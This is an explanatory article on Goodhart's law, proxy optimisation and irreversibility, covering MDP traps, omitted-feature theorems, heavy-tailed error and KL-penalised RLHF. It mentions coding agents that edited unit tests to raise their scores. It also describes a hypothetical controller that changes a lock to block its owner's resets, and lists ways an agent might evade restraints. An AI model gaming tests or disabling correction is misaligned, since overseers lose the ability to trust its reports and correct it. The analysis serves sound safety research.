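# Irreversibility and Goodhart's law: when optimising a proxy leads to catastrophe rather than recoverable loss

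## Proxy objectives, recoverable losses and absorbing states

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a central bank uses it to steer the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put the idea in general terms. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to the benchmarks that rank AI systems. Once developers train on the test items, report results selectively or tune a system to its raters' tastes, its benchmark score increasingly measures that tuning rather than its ability.

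Suppose a school wants its pupils to learn mathematics and sets a test to find out whether they do. If the teachers then drill exam technique, scores go up, and a high score becomes weaker evidence that a pupil knows any mathematics. Similarly, developers often reward a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, for passing unit tests, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code works. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) refers to recent reports of agents that modified the tests to improve their scores.

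The principal is the person or group an agent acts for, such as the school or the developers. The true objective is what the principal values, and it is modelled as a reward or utility function even if nobody could state it in full. The proxy objective is what the agent optimises instead, such as exam scores or passed tests. Goodhart loss is the true value lost because the agent optimised the proxy. Over-optimisation means optimising the proxy past the point at which true value starts to fall.

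The losses in both examples are recoverable. The school can change the exam next year, and the developers can restore the tests and bar the agent from editing them. Marklund and colleagues describe most published examples of reward hacking, the exploitation of a flaw in an objective, as benign, and say that designers can typically repair the objective. Yet some of the gravest warnings about AI start from the same mechanism. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) use the name "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" for the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction, but they take no position on whether it is true. The exam example alone doesn't explain how optimising a proxy could cause a loss that severe.

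### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The standard classification comes from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, who distinguish four mechanisms.

- Regressional: the proxy equals the true goal plus noise, so whoever picks the options with the highest scores also picks the luckiest noise, and the true value comes out lower than the score promised.
- Extremal: strong selection pushes the world into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in a storm beyond its design limits.
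- Causal: the intervention itself breaks the link, as when a builder relies on a model of wind speed and then puts up so many windmills that they slow the wind.
- Adversarial: another agent with goals of its own exploits the metric, as in the story, possibly only a legend, that a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India led people to breed cobras.

The mechanisms differ in how much harm they do. Regressional error is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but in the simple case the chosen option only falls short of its score, and options with high scores are still better on average than options with low ones. The cobra bounty, if it happened, left more cobras than there were before. Manheim and Garrabrant define all four mechanisms by the collapse of a statistical relationship between proxy and goal. Their definitions don't cover how long the damage lasts or whether anyone can repair it, which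 can only be discussed with a model that includes time.

### A machine that can run well, run badly or burn down

Suppose an automatic controller runs a workshop machine. The owner wants sound parts, but the controller maximises a count of all parts, including defective ones. At low speed the machine runs well and makes sound parts worth 1 an hour. At high speed it runs badly. The count rises faster, but most of the output is scrap and the sound parts are worth only 0.4 an hour. A reset returns the machine to good order but takes one hour, during which it makes nothing. At high speed the machine may also catch fire, after which it can never make anything again.

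This is a small Markov decision process, or MDP, the usual model for decisions made over time. *Planning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines an MDP by its states, its actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and the reward for each such move. The next state depends only on the current state and action. So a machine that has run fast for a week is no more likely to catch fire in the next hour than one that sped up this morning, unless the modeller adds a state for wear.

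A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The controller's policy is to run fast, because that raises the count. A fire would stop the count too, so a controller that plans far ahead will run fast only if the extra parts outweigh the risk. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines regret as the expected utility of the best policy for an environment minus the expected utility that the agent achieves there. Regret equals Goodhart loss when utility is measured by the true objective and the proxy is the agent's only flaw.

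The best policy for the machine earns 1 an hour. If the controller runs the machine fast for ten hours and the owner then resets it, the regret is 6 for the ten bad hours plus 1 for the reset. The total is 7 whether the owner counts 100 hours or 10,000. If the machine instead burns down at the end of the same ten bad hours, the regret is 96 over 100 hours and 9,996 over 10,000.

How much the fire matters therefore depends on the horizon, meaning how far ahead value counts. A modeller can set the horizon as a fixed number of steps or through a discount factor γ, a number at least 0 and less than 1 that shrinks later rewards, so that the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + .... With γ at 0.99, the whole future is worth at most 100 hours of full production, because 1/(1 − γ) is 100. With γ at 0.9, it is worth at most 10, so losing the machine for ever is no worse than losing ten good hours today. At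 the other extreme, the textbook mentions the long-run average reward, which ignores any finite run of mistakes and depends only on where the agent ends up, so the burned machine loses all its value and the reset machine loses none.

"Burned down" is an absorbing state, meaning a state that is never left once entered. An absorbing set is a group of states with the same property. Absorbing states need not be bad. The textbook uses them to mark the end of a task, with zero reward inside and, if the agent has reached its goal, a positive reward on entry. A trap is a state after which the best attainable true value is permanently lower than before. Kosoy gives an equivalent test in terms of regret, which after a trap must grow at least in proportion to time, as it does for the burned machine. A trap need not involve a single absorbing state. If the fire had only warped the frame, so that the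 machine could still switch between slow and slower, neither state would be absorbing, but the owner would still be in a trap. Some irreversible steps do no harm, such as taking the machine out of a packing crate it will never go back into.

It is also common to make the opposite assumption, that the environment is communicating, which means that every state can be reached from every other under some policy and there are no traps. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) notes that recovery is then always possible after one wrong action. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) measure how hard recovery can be by the diameter D. This is the average time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that time is longest. A learner that reaches a bad state may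 therefore need up to D steps on average to get back. The workshop machine has a diameter of one hour without the fire, but no finite diameter with it, because no policy leads back from the state after the fire.

Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, calls the communicating assumption fairly standard for work on regret under average reward. The assumption requires only that the diameter D be finite, so D can still be enormous. A repair that takes a million hours is of little use to an owner planning for 10,000.

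### The claim

The claim under examination is about models. It holds that a formal model of proxy optimisation supports a conclusion of catastrophe, as opposed to a shortfall, only if the model contains at least one of the following:

(a) states that the system cannot leave;

(b) limited chances for the principal to correct the objective;

(c) loss of the principal's power to correct it.

All three assumptions make a loss permanent and are easy to confuse, but a model can contain one without the others.

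A permanent state alone can make a loss unrecoverable, even when the owner can correct the objective. Suppose the owner stands next to a machine whose controller obeys every instruction, and can rewrite the controller's objective each hour. The machine can still burn between two inspections, and no new objective will restore it.

Suppose there is no fire, but the owner mounts the machine on a space probe and nobody can change its objective after launch. A reset would work at any time, so the environment is communicating, but the controller gets no credit for a reset and never makes one. The machine runs badly for ever, and its regret is 60 after 100 hours and 6,000 after 10,000. Regret grows in proportion to time, as it did after the fire, even though the model contains no trap. The main result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* rests on a similar assumption, that the designer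 specifies the proxy once, before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then picks a policy, and the environment returns an outcome. An outcome can stand for a whole history, but the model does not record whether anyone could have found a way out of it. Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating of the objective would avert the bad result.

Loss of control is different because the agent itself removes the owner's ability to correct it. The machine is back in the workshop, it cannot burn, and the owner comes by every hour with full authority to reset it. But a reset would lower the parts count by an hour's production, so the controller changes the lock on the panel. The environment is still communicating by definition, because some policy leads back to good order, regardless of who gets to choose it. But the owner has no corrections left, and the losses from then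 on look like those on the probe. A fixed number of corrections is enough to model the probe, whereas a model of the workshop needs an action by which the agent reduces that number. Kovarik and colleagues list several ways a very capable agent might get past restrictions, including acting through other people or institutions, building tools or copies of itself, disabling the mechanism that restrains it, or doing something its designers did not foresee.

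A model supports the argument for catastrophe only if it includes something permanent, but this does not mean that a model without anything permanent is inaccurate. Such a model might describe real systems well, and might even be presented with a story about catastrophe, but the catastrophe would not follow from the model. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate this with the argument that a rocket pointed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon cannot settle that argument, however accurate it is otherwise, and its failure to do so is no evidence that the rocket will land.

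The claim also does not imply that every permanent loss is a catastrophe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a robot that knocks over a vase and breaks it. The vase stays broken, and the owner is worse off than with no robot at all, but nobody would call that a catastrophe.

### Three questions to keep apart

Whether the claim is right depends on three questions that discussions of AI risk often run together.

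When a theorem shows that optimising a proxy leads to a poor result, "poor" may mean that the agent did less good than it could have, that it left people worse off than before, or that it left them permanently worse off. Many theorems measure only the distance from the best possible outcome, and an agent can fall far short of that and still leave people better off than before.

Modellers must also decide where to put the catastrophic threshold, the line between an outcome that is merely worse and one that counts as a catastrophe. The vase example suggests that the size of the loss matters. Marklund and colleagues therefore measure how far the agent's performance falls below the baseline value, which is the true value obtained if no agent is deployed. The burned machine example suggests a different test, whether anyone can undo the loss. A huge loss that people make good within a year would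 count as a catastrophe only under the first test, and a small permanent loss only under the second.

Permanent states change a model's conclusions, since even a small chance of fire each hour makes a fire close to certain if the machine runs at high speed for long enough. They also make the mathematics harder. Kosoy points out that most known guarantees for learning agents either assume an environment without traps or divide time into episodes, with the world reset each time or earlier mistakes taken as given when performance is measured. Without those assumptions, an agent that learns by trial and error may make a fatal error while it is still learning. Kovarik and colleagues would like a model simple enough for experts to find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal, which is possible in toy MDPs but not in the real world. But they find that each feature a model needs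 before it can inform an argument about extinction seems to make the model significantly more complex.

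## Models in which the proxy omits part of what people value

An objective can fail because it leaves out something people value. A video site that ranks posts by clicks ignores accuracy and how users feel afterwards, so both may get worse as the site gets better at collecting clicks. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this problem mathematically and proves that, under certain conditions, the Goodhart loss can be arbitrarily large. The model is far simpler than an MDP and contains no traps. If it still showed that catastrophe could occur, it would cast doubt on the claim that catastrophe requires something permanent.

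### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, ..., s_L), one for each feature the principal cares about. Each feature i has a lower bound bᵢ. A cost function C represents limited resources, and a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0 and every feature is at or above its lower bound. The cost function and the principal's true utility U are both continuous and strictly increasing in every feature, so increasing one feature while holding the others fixed uses more resources and makes the principal better off.

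The principal can change the world only through the agent and cannot list everything that matters. The proxy objective therefore depends on only J of the L features, and it too increases strictly in each feature it includes. The agent starts from some feasible state and moves through other feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the agent's route or algorithm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to objectives that include every feature but weigh them wrongly.

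Their example is a system that recommends content. True utility is the sum of four features the designers care about: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the agent optimises the proxy, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two features the proxy includes.

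### Why every omitted feature falls to its floor

A state cannot maximise the proxy if some omitted feature k is still above its floor.

1. The agent can lower k slightly. The proxy score stays the same, because k is not part of it.
2. The cost falls, because cost increases strictly with every feature. Some of the budget is now free.
3. The agent can spend the free budget on an included feature j. Since the cost function is continuous, some small increase in j is affordable.
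4. The proxy score is now higher than before, so the earlier state was not the best one.

The argument works for any omitted feature above its floor, so if the agent's path converges, it must converge to a state in which every omitted feature is at its floor. The agent will give up a large amount of k for even a tiny gain in j that improves its score, however much the principal cares about k.

The proof requires that the agent be able to trade any feature for any other. In the model, features compete for the budget and never support one another, but real features often do. A school, for example, would struggle to raise its exam scores very far without teaching some mathematics. The more closely an omitted feature is linked to an included one, the less the theorem applies, at least until an agent is capable enough to separate them.

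Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the proof does not use the assumption that true utility increases in every feature. The proof therefore also covers a principal who cares only about x but has the agent maximise y because the two were correlated in the past. If x and y compete for the same budget, the agent drives x to its minimum, however strong that correlation was.

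Pushing an omitted feature to its floor can be harmless. In one of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. With both floors at zero, the agent ends at x = 0 and y = 5, where true utility is 10, the highest feasible value. A unit of y uses as much of the budget as a unit of x and adds twice as much true utility, so the principal would also choose x = 0.

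### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore needed a further condition to separate harmless cases from harmful ones. They call a problem u-costly, for some number u, if true utility ends up at or below u in the limit whenever the agent drives the proxy to its highest value. (Neth writes x-costly for the same idea.) If a problem is u-costly for a very low u, every route the agent can take to that highest value leaves the principal very badly off.

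The condition is that, for every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be compact, which for lists of real numbers means closed and bounded. The set is always closed here because C and U are continuous, so it only needs to be bounded. This means one cannot move forever in any direction while keeping C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u. The floors are not part of the definition. The harmless example fails the condition because one can keep lowering x by 2 and raising y by 1 forever, which leaves true utility unchanged and keeps reducing C.

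The theorem is that compactness holds if and only if, for every u, every proxy of the kind described and every omitted feature k, there is a threshold B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever the floor of k lies below B.

The proof that compactness leads to harm reuses the exchange of features. The set of feasible states with true utility of at least u is compact, so the proxy has a maximum on it. If the lower bound on k is low enough, the agent can start from the state where the proxy reaches that maximum, lower k a little more and raise an included feature, which gives a higher proxy score than any state in the set. An agent that pushes the proxy as high as possible must therefore eventually stay above that maximum, where true utility is below u. Conversely, if compactness fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy and a path along which the proxy rises as far as it can while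 true utility keeps returning to u or above.

Compactness is easier to accept than it sounds because it follows from a form of diminishing returns. It holds if utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms for the features, marginal cost never drops below some fixed positive amount, and the ratio of each feature's marginal utility to its marginal cost tends to zero as the feature grows, without ever rising. Many goods plausibly behave like this. For example, more advertising revenue is worth having at first, but each further unit adds less and takes more from everything else.

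### An example with two features

Neth illustrates the model with two features, happiness x and beauty y. The budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither feature can fall below zero, and true utility is x + y. Since beauty is hard to measure, the proxy is x alone.

The best feasible state splits the budget equally, so that 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10. Both features are then about 3.32, and true utility is about 6.64. An agent that maximises only x lowers y to zero. This still uses 1 unit of the budget, because 2⁰ = 1, and the remaining 19 units allow x to reach about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25.

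Whether this harms the principal depends on the starting state. From (3, 3), true utility falls from 6 to 4.25. From (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 4.25, so the principal is better off for having used the agent, even though the proxy ignores half of what the principal values and the agent has destroyed all the beauty.

True utility need not start falling as soon as the agent moves from (3, 3). If the agent lowers y only when it has to, it can first raise x to about 3.58 with y unchanged, which brings true utility to 6.58, close to the best possible. After that, it can raise x only by lowering y. When x reaches 4, y has fallen to 2 and true utility is back at 6. Raising x by the last quarter of a point lowers y from 2 to 0.

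The floor of y determines how far things can go. The table keeps everything else in the example fixed and moves only that floor.

| Floor of y | Final x | Final true utility | Change from (3, 3) | Change from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 | −0.83 | +1.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 | −2.71 | −0.71 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | −11.68 | −9.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 | −101.68 | −99.68 |

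The example satisfies compactness in every row, because the budget and the utility function never change. The threshold B from the theorem is 2 for a principal who starts at (3, 3) and about −0.26 for one who starts at (2, 2). The agent does no harm relative to the start when the floor is above B, but does enormous harm when the floor is far below it. Lowering the floor from 0 to −100 gives the agent less than 0.1 more x and lowers the principal's true utility by about 100 points.

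### Neth's objections to compactness

Neth's first objection is based on this dependence on the floor. The theorem shows that optimising the proxy would be harmful if the floors were low enough, but it gives no reason to think that they are. In Neth's example, the floor at zero protects the principal who starts at (2, 2) from this harm.

The objection also changes what "arbitrarily large loss" means. Once the floors are fixed, true utility can never fall below its value with every feature at its floor, however long the agent continues. The theorem holds the cost and utility functions fixed and compares worlds with lower and lower floors, so the loss can grow without limit across those worlds but not within any one of them. In the content example, the constraint is on squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up budget, and the agent stops at zero. (Below zero, the example breaks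 the model's assumption that cost rises with every feature.) Revenue and engagement quality end at about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1, which is a serious but limited shortfall from the best feasible total of 20.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function that is bounded below. If true utility can never be less than some number m, every feasible state is worth at least m, so the set in the definition contains all the feasible states. With the floors ignored, that set extends downward without limit, so it is not compact. Yet a limit to how bad things can get should not make proxies safe. Neth replaces x + y in the example with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, but the best state is still at x = y ≈ 3.32, an agent maximising x still goes to the corner, and the principal who started at (3, 3) still loses.

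On the new scale, however, that principal loses much less. True utility falls from about 0.998 to about 0.986, and no floor, however low, could make the loss greater than 1. Both versions of true utility rank every state in the same order and differ only in the size of the gaps. So whether an incomplete proxy does harm can be independent of the utility scale, but a theorem about unlimited loss depends on the scale, because it requires a principal whose utility can fall without limit. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty.

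### Balance

Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. An agent that maximises the proxy drives every omitted feature to its floor, so it cannot end in such a state. The resulting shortfall, which Neth calls the ideal proxy loss, is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility where the proxy is highest. It is about 2.40 in the two-feature example, whatever the starting point. It is also the most true utility that a principal should give up to find out the true objective and maximise it instead, if that is possible.

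To defend Minimal Balance, Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The proxy represents only some of these people, and a fair settlement would hardly leave the others with nothing. But Minimal Balance implies only that the agent falls short of the best outcome. It holds even in the example from (2, 2), where the agent makes things better.

Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It requires that some omitted feature starts above its floor and matters so much that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the status quo, meaning the starting state. The condition holds from (3, 3), because the start is worth 6 and no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails from (2, 2). The actual proxy loss, which is true utility at the start minus true utility where the proxy is highest, is 1.75 in the first case and −0.25 in the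 second. The comparison with the status quo resembles the baseline value of Marklund and colleagues, but Neth's status quo is fixed, while their baseline includes the changes that would happen without the agent.

Actual Balance explains harm better than compactness does, because it applies to bounded utility functions and takes the floors into account. But it comes close to assuming its conclusion. The theorem already establishes that the agent will drive the omitted features to their floors, and Actual Balance then assumes that such states are worse than today's. The explanation therefore depends on whether that assumption is true of a given proxy. It seems true for a research department that counts publications and ignores their significance, since no number of worthless papers would make up for the lost significance. It is less obviously true when the starting point is poor, since almost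 any use of idle resources might then be an improvement.

A more serious limitation for an argument about catastrophe is that Actual Balance depends only on how true utility ranks the states, not on how much better or worse one is than another. Neth counts this reliance on ranking as an advantage, because people who doubt that value has a numerical scale can still accept the condition. But Actual Balance holds equally whether the principal loses a little or nearly everything, so at most it can support the conclusion that the agent leaves people worse off than before.

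### A floor is not a trap

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has a variable t that they call time, but t only puts the agent's states in order. True utility is not summed over t, so a century at the floor is no worse than an hour there. The agent can also move from any feasible state to any other, since it can always lower every feature to its floor and build up again from there, so the environment would be communicating if it were written as an MDP. For example, after the agent has reached (4.25, 0), the state (3, 3) is still feasible, and an agent with a better objective could return to it.

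The floors therefore play the same role in this model as an absorbing state would. The burned-out workshop machine cost its owner 1 an hour, and the loss became large because it went on forever. In the model of omitted features, the loss becomes large because a feature can fall a very long way before it reaches its floor. In both cases, the loss is large because of an assumption the modeller adds, which does not follow from the flaw in the proxy.

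The substitution hides whether a loss can be reversed. Suppose one omitted feature is the stock of paper in an office and another is the number of fish of a species that lives in a single lake. Both have a floor of zero, and the model treats the two floors alike, even though the office can order more paper and nobody can bring back the fish. To distinguish them, a modeller has to add dynamics in which zero fish is an absorbing state.

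*Consequences of Misaligned AI* opens with the legend of King Midas, which has the same ambiguity. Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold. In the paper's version he starves, but in Ovid's the god lets him wash the gift away in a river. The wish is equally incomplete in both versions, and the model fits them equally well.

The model does include a kind of permanence, since the principal gives the agent a single proxy and the agent optimises it for all time. This is an extreme case of limited chances to correct the objective. The guaranteed loss depends on nobody ever stepping in, so the theorem is not a counterexample to the claim that catastrophe requires permanence. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the guarantee disappears once the principal can update the proxy or switch the agent off. Someone who counts any large enough loss as a catastrophe, even a brief one, could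 still reply that a fast agent might drive utility very low before the first correction, but the model has no time scale for checking this.

### Objectives that people revise

Sceptics regard the fixed proxy as the least realistic part of these models. In a 2019 exchange that Ben Pace reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, argued that designers need a way to change objectives quickly when problems appear, and that they would have to be rather incompetent not to build one. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

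The two-feature example favours this view. Suppose the principal starts at (3, 3), checks after every quarter-point rise in x, and can tell only whether things have got better or worse. True utility goes from 6 to 6.25, then to 6.5, then to 6.46. A principal who stops the agent at that first decline ends up above the starting point and within 0.2 of the optimum, without measuring beauty. Neth recommends much the same strategy, called "chill optimization", in which the principal stops when things get worse, looks for a better proxy and starts again.

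But the principal has to notice that true utility is falling. Two checks later it is 4.25, so most of the damage happens within one interval between checks. Neth warns that a proxy's effects can arrive late, that true utility may be hard to judge when it depends on things nobody can measure, and that a decline may have some other cause. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a related point in the debate by comparing omitted features to externalities, the side effects that a price or contract leaves out. Governments can measure and tax air pollution, but the manipulation of people's preferences is much harder to measure.

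Russell also drew the opposite lesson from Facebook's history. The company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, and replaced it only afterwards. "Fortunately they were able to reset it," he wrote. Marklund and colleagues also regard flawed objectives as typically repairable, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance, so the repair comes after the harm. That delay is tolerable when the omitted feature is the quality of a news feed, which can improve again under a new objective, but a later repair would not have helped the fish.

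## Statistical and reinforcement-learning models of over-optimisation

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent does harm because the features people value compete for a limited budget. Another family of models has no budget, and the proxy is a noisy measurement of true value. These models show how much true value people get when they pick the options that measure highest.

Suppose a foundation funds the grant proposals that reviewers score highest. Each proposal has a true value V, which nobody can observe, and a score U = V + X, where X is the reviewers' error. The foundation optimises the proxy U by funding only proposals with U ≥ t, so a higher threshold t means more optimisation. The quantity of interest is E[V | U ≥ t], the average true value of the funded proposals.

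### Thin and heavy tails

Suppose first that V and X are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same spread. A proposal that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 6 is worth 3. On average, half of a high score is luck, but the foundation still gains from raising the minimum score.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from optimising a proxy depends critically on the tail of the error distribution, which determines how common very large errors are. A tail is heavy if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does under a power law.

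In two of their cases, true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the errors follow an exponential distribution, which is just too thin to count as heavy-tailed, and average 0.05. Once the bar is above 1, no proposal can pass on its true value alone, and a worthless proposal needs a larger error than a valuable one. A proposal worth 1 is about 485 million times as likely to pass as a proposal worth 0, and this ratio is the same for a bar of 2 and a bar of 200. The average true value of the proposals that pass therefore levels off at about 0.95, and raising the bar further neither improves nor worsens it.

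Now suppose the probability of an error above x falls in proportion to x^−2.5. The proposal worth 1 is then only 1.3 times as likely as the worthless one to pass a bar of 10, and only 1.03 times as likely to pass a bar of 100, so passing a high bar is almost no evidence of value. As the foundation raises the bar, the average true value of the proposals that pass first rises and then falls back towards 0.5, the average for proposals picked at random.

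El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for such errors. If ρ is the correlation between score and value among all the options, selection can become counter-productive once the fraction kept is smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). Even with a correlation of 0.99, it is risky to keep fewer than the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule does not apply when true value has an even heavier tail than the error. The highest scores then mostly reflect exceptional value, and the proxy becomes more reliable as selection becomes stricter.

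### The meaning of "catastrophic Goodhart"

In their blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa call the heavy-tailed result "catastrophic Goodhart". As the threshold t rises, E[V | U ≥ t] returns to the unconditional average E[V], so selection yields large errors and no average gain in V. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that this happens when V and X are independent, X has a well-behaved heavy tail, and the tail of V is thinner than that of X by more than a linear factor.

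"Bad" in this theorem means no better than not optimising. One reader objected in the post's discussion that this only leaves everyone where they started, and that a company might conclude the worst case is harmless. Thomas and Kwa replied that they had meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model's loss of skill at one task when developers train it on another. Such a model does not become much worse than random at the first task. They had not studied unboundedly bad outcomes because their assumptions rule them out.

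If the error is independent of true value, a more valuable option needs a smaller error in its favour to pass. Selection therefore either shifts the mix towards more valuable options or leaves it unchanged, so the average true value never falls below its starting level.

The reply also gave a reason to worry about the starting level. A very capable system that behaved as if nobody had optimised it might irreversibly put the world into a random state, which would be a global catastrophe. That may be right, but it requires the extra assumption that the unoptimised system would cause irreversible harm. The theorem shows only that optimisation fails to improve on the starting level.

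The foundation can undo its loss by lowering the bar in the next round, since the model does not include time and a bad choice does not affect later options. A modeller could represent permanent outcomes by letting V stand for the value of everything that follows from a proposal, including any irreversible disaster. The proof would still work if V had a finite mean and a thin enough upper tail. But as long as the error stayed independent of V, the worst disasters would be no more common among the chosen proposals than among all proposals.

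### Errors that depend on true value

It is a strong assumption that a proxy's error is independent of true value. A proposal that misleads its reviewers, for example, may be both worthless and overrated for the same reason. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but a thicker tail for worse options. The highest scores then come from terrible options, and as the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the options that pass it falls without limit.

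They also simulate a recommender system whose suggestions shift a user's tastes. Designers test 100,000 candidate algorithms on a model of the user that underestimates this effect. Test score and true value are correlated at 0.8 across the candidates. The best candidate has a true value of 56,539, but the one with the highest test score has a true value of 986. Even this loss is recoverable in principle, because the user's current taste is a weighted average of a fixed preference and all past content, so better content would slowly shift it back.

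In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption and define four outcomes by what happens as the threshold rises.

| Outcome | Correlation of proxy and true value above the bar | Average true value above the bar |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Any | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
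| Strong | Any | Falls to its minimum |

In this vocabulary, catastrophic Goodhart counts as weak, because true value returns to its average and not to its minimum.

When V and X are jointly normal and V has the larger variance, the outcome is benign whether or not they are correlated. The average true value grows in proportion to the bar, with slope (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of V, b the variance of X and c their covariance. If V has the smaller variance, selection can steadily lower the average true value even though no tail is heavy. For example, the slope is −0.25 when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. However, such a proxy is negatively correlated with true value from the start, so few people would choose it.

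In their example of the strong outcome, V is thin-tailed, averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, while the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when V is small. If the probability of an error above x is 1/x², a bar of 100 lowers the average true value to about 0.0001. If that probability is 1/x³, a thinner tail, the same bar lowers it to about 0.000001. The thinner tail makes the average fall faster here, the reverse of what the independent models suggest, because only options with very little true value can produce such large errors.

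How bad the strong outcome is depends on what the minimum of V represents, just as the harm from an omitted feature depended on its floor. A minimum of zero could mean a worthless grant or the end of the foundation. The proof covers both cases because it concerns only the joint distribution of two numbers. The minimum could be catastrophic if V is interpreted to include permanent states.

### Training with a penalty for leaving the base model

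In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start from a base language model, fit a reward model to people's judgements of its answers, and train the language model to earn high reward. They usually penalise its divergence from the base model to keep it from exploiting errors in the reward model. With this penalty, the training objective is E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀), where U is the reward model's score, π is the trained policy, π₀ is the base policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. For distributions P and Q, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(P‖Q) is the sum of P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x.

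Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely. If the base model's reward has a heavy tail, then for any target average reward and any positive limit on KL divergence, some policy exceeds the target while staying below the limit. The policy copies the base model nearly all the time and very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous reward. Moving a probability of 10/t onto answers with reward above t raises the average reward by about 10 or more. The table gives the resulting divergence when the base model's reward exceeds t with probability e^−t (thin tail) or t^−3 (heavy tail).

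| Reward t of the rare answers | Share of answers | KL, thin tail | KL, heavy tail | Rényi divergence of order 2, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

With a thin-tailed reward, gaining 10 points requires a divergence of about 10 at either threshold. With a heavy-tailed reward, the required divergence shrinks towards zero as the answers become rarer and more extreme. If true utility is thin-tailed, a policy this close to the base model also has nearly the same average true utility. The proxy reward can therefore go to infinity while people get nothing more than the base model gave them.

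If V and X are independent and both thin-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the penalty works. As developers weaken it, the best policy's true utility grows without limit. This result also requires independence. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is normal with variance 1, and only options with V between −1 and 1 have any error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from options in that range, so average true value cannot keep growing. They put its limit at 0, but direct calculation gives 1, because a higher V still raises the score within that range. They suspect that dependence of this kind explains why other researchers have measured over-optimisation in language models whose reward models seem to be thin-tailed.

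They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found that rewards mostly looked close to normally distributed, with one ambiguous case. A search for extreme answers found little worth exploiting. A policy that gave the best answer from the search 1% of the time would gain about 0.026 in reward at a KL divergence of 13.35. The theorem shows only that the bad policies exist, and training may never find them. A bounded reward would rule them out, although it could introduce other errors where true value is heavy-tailed, as in stock trading.

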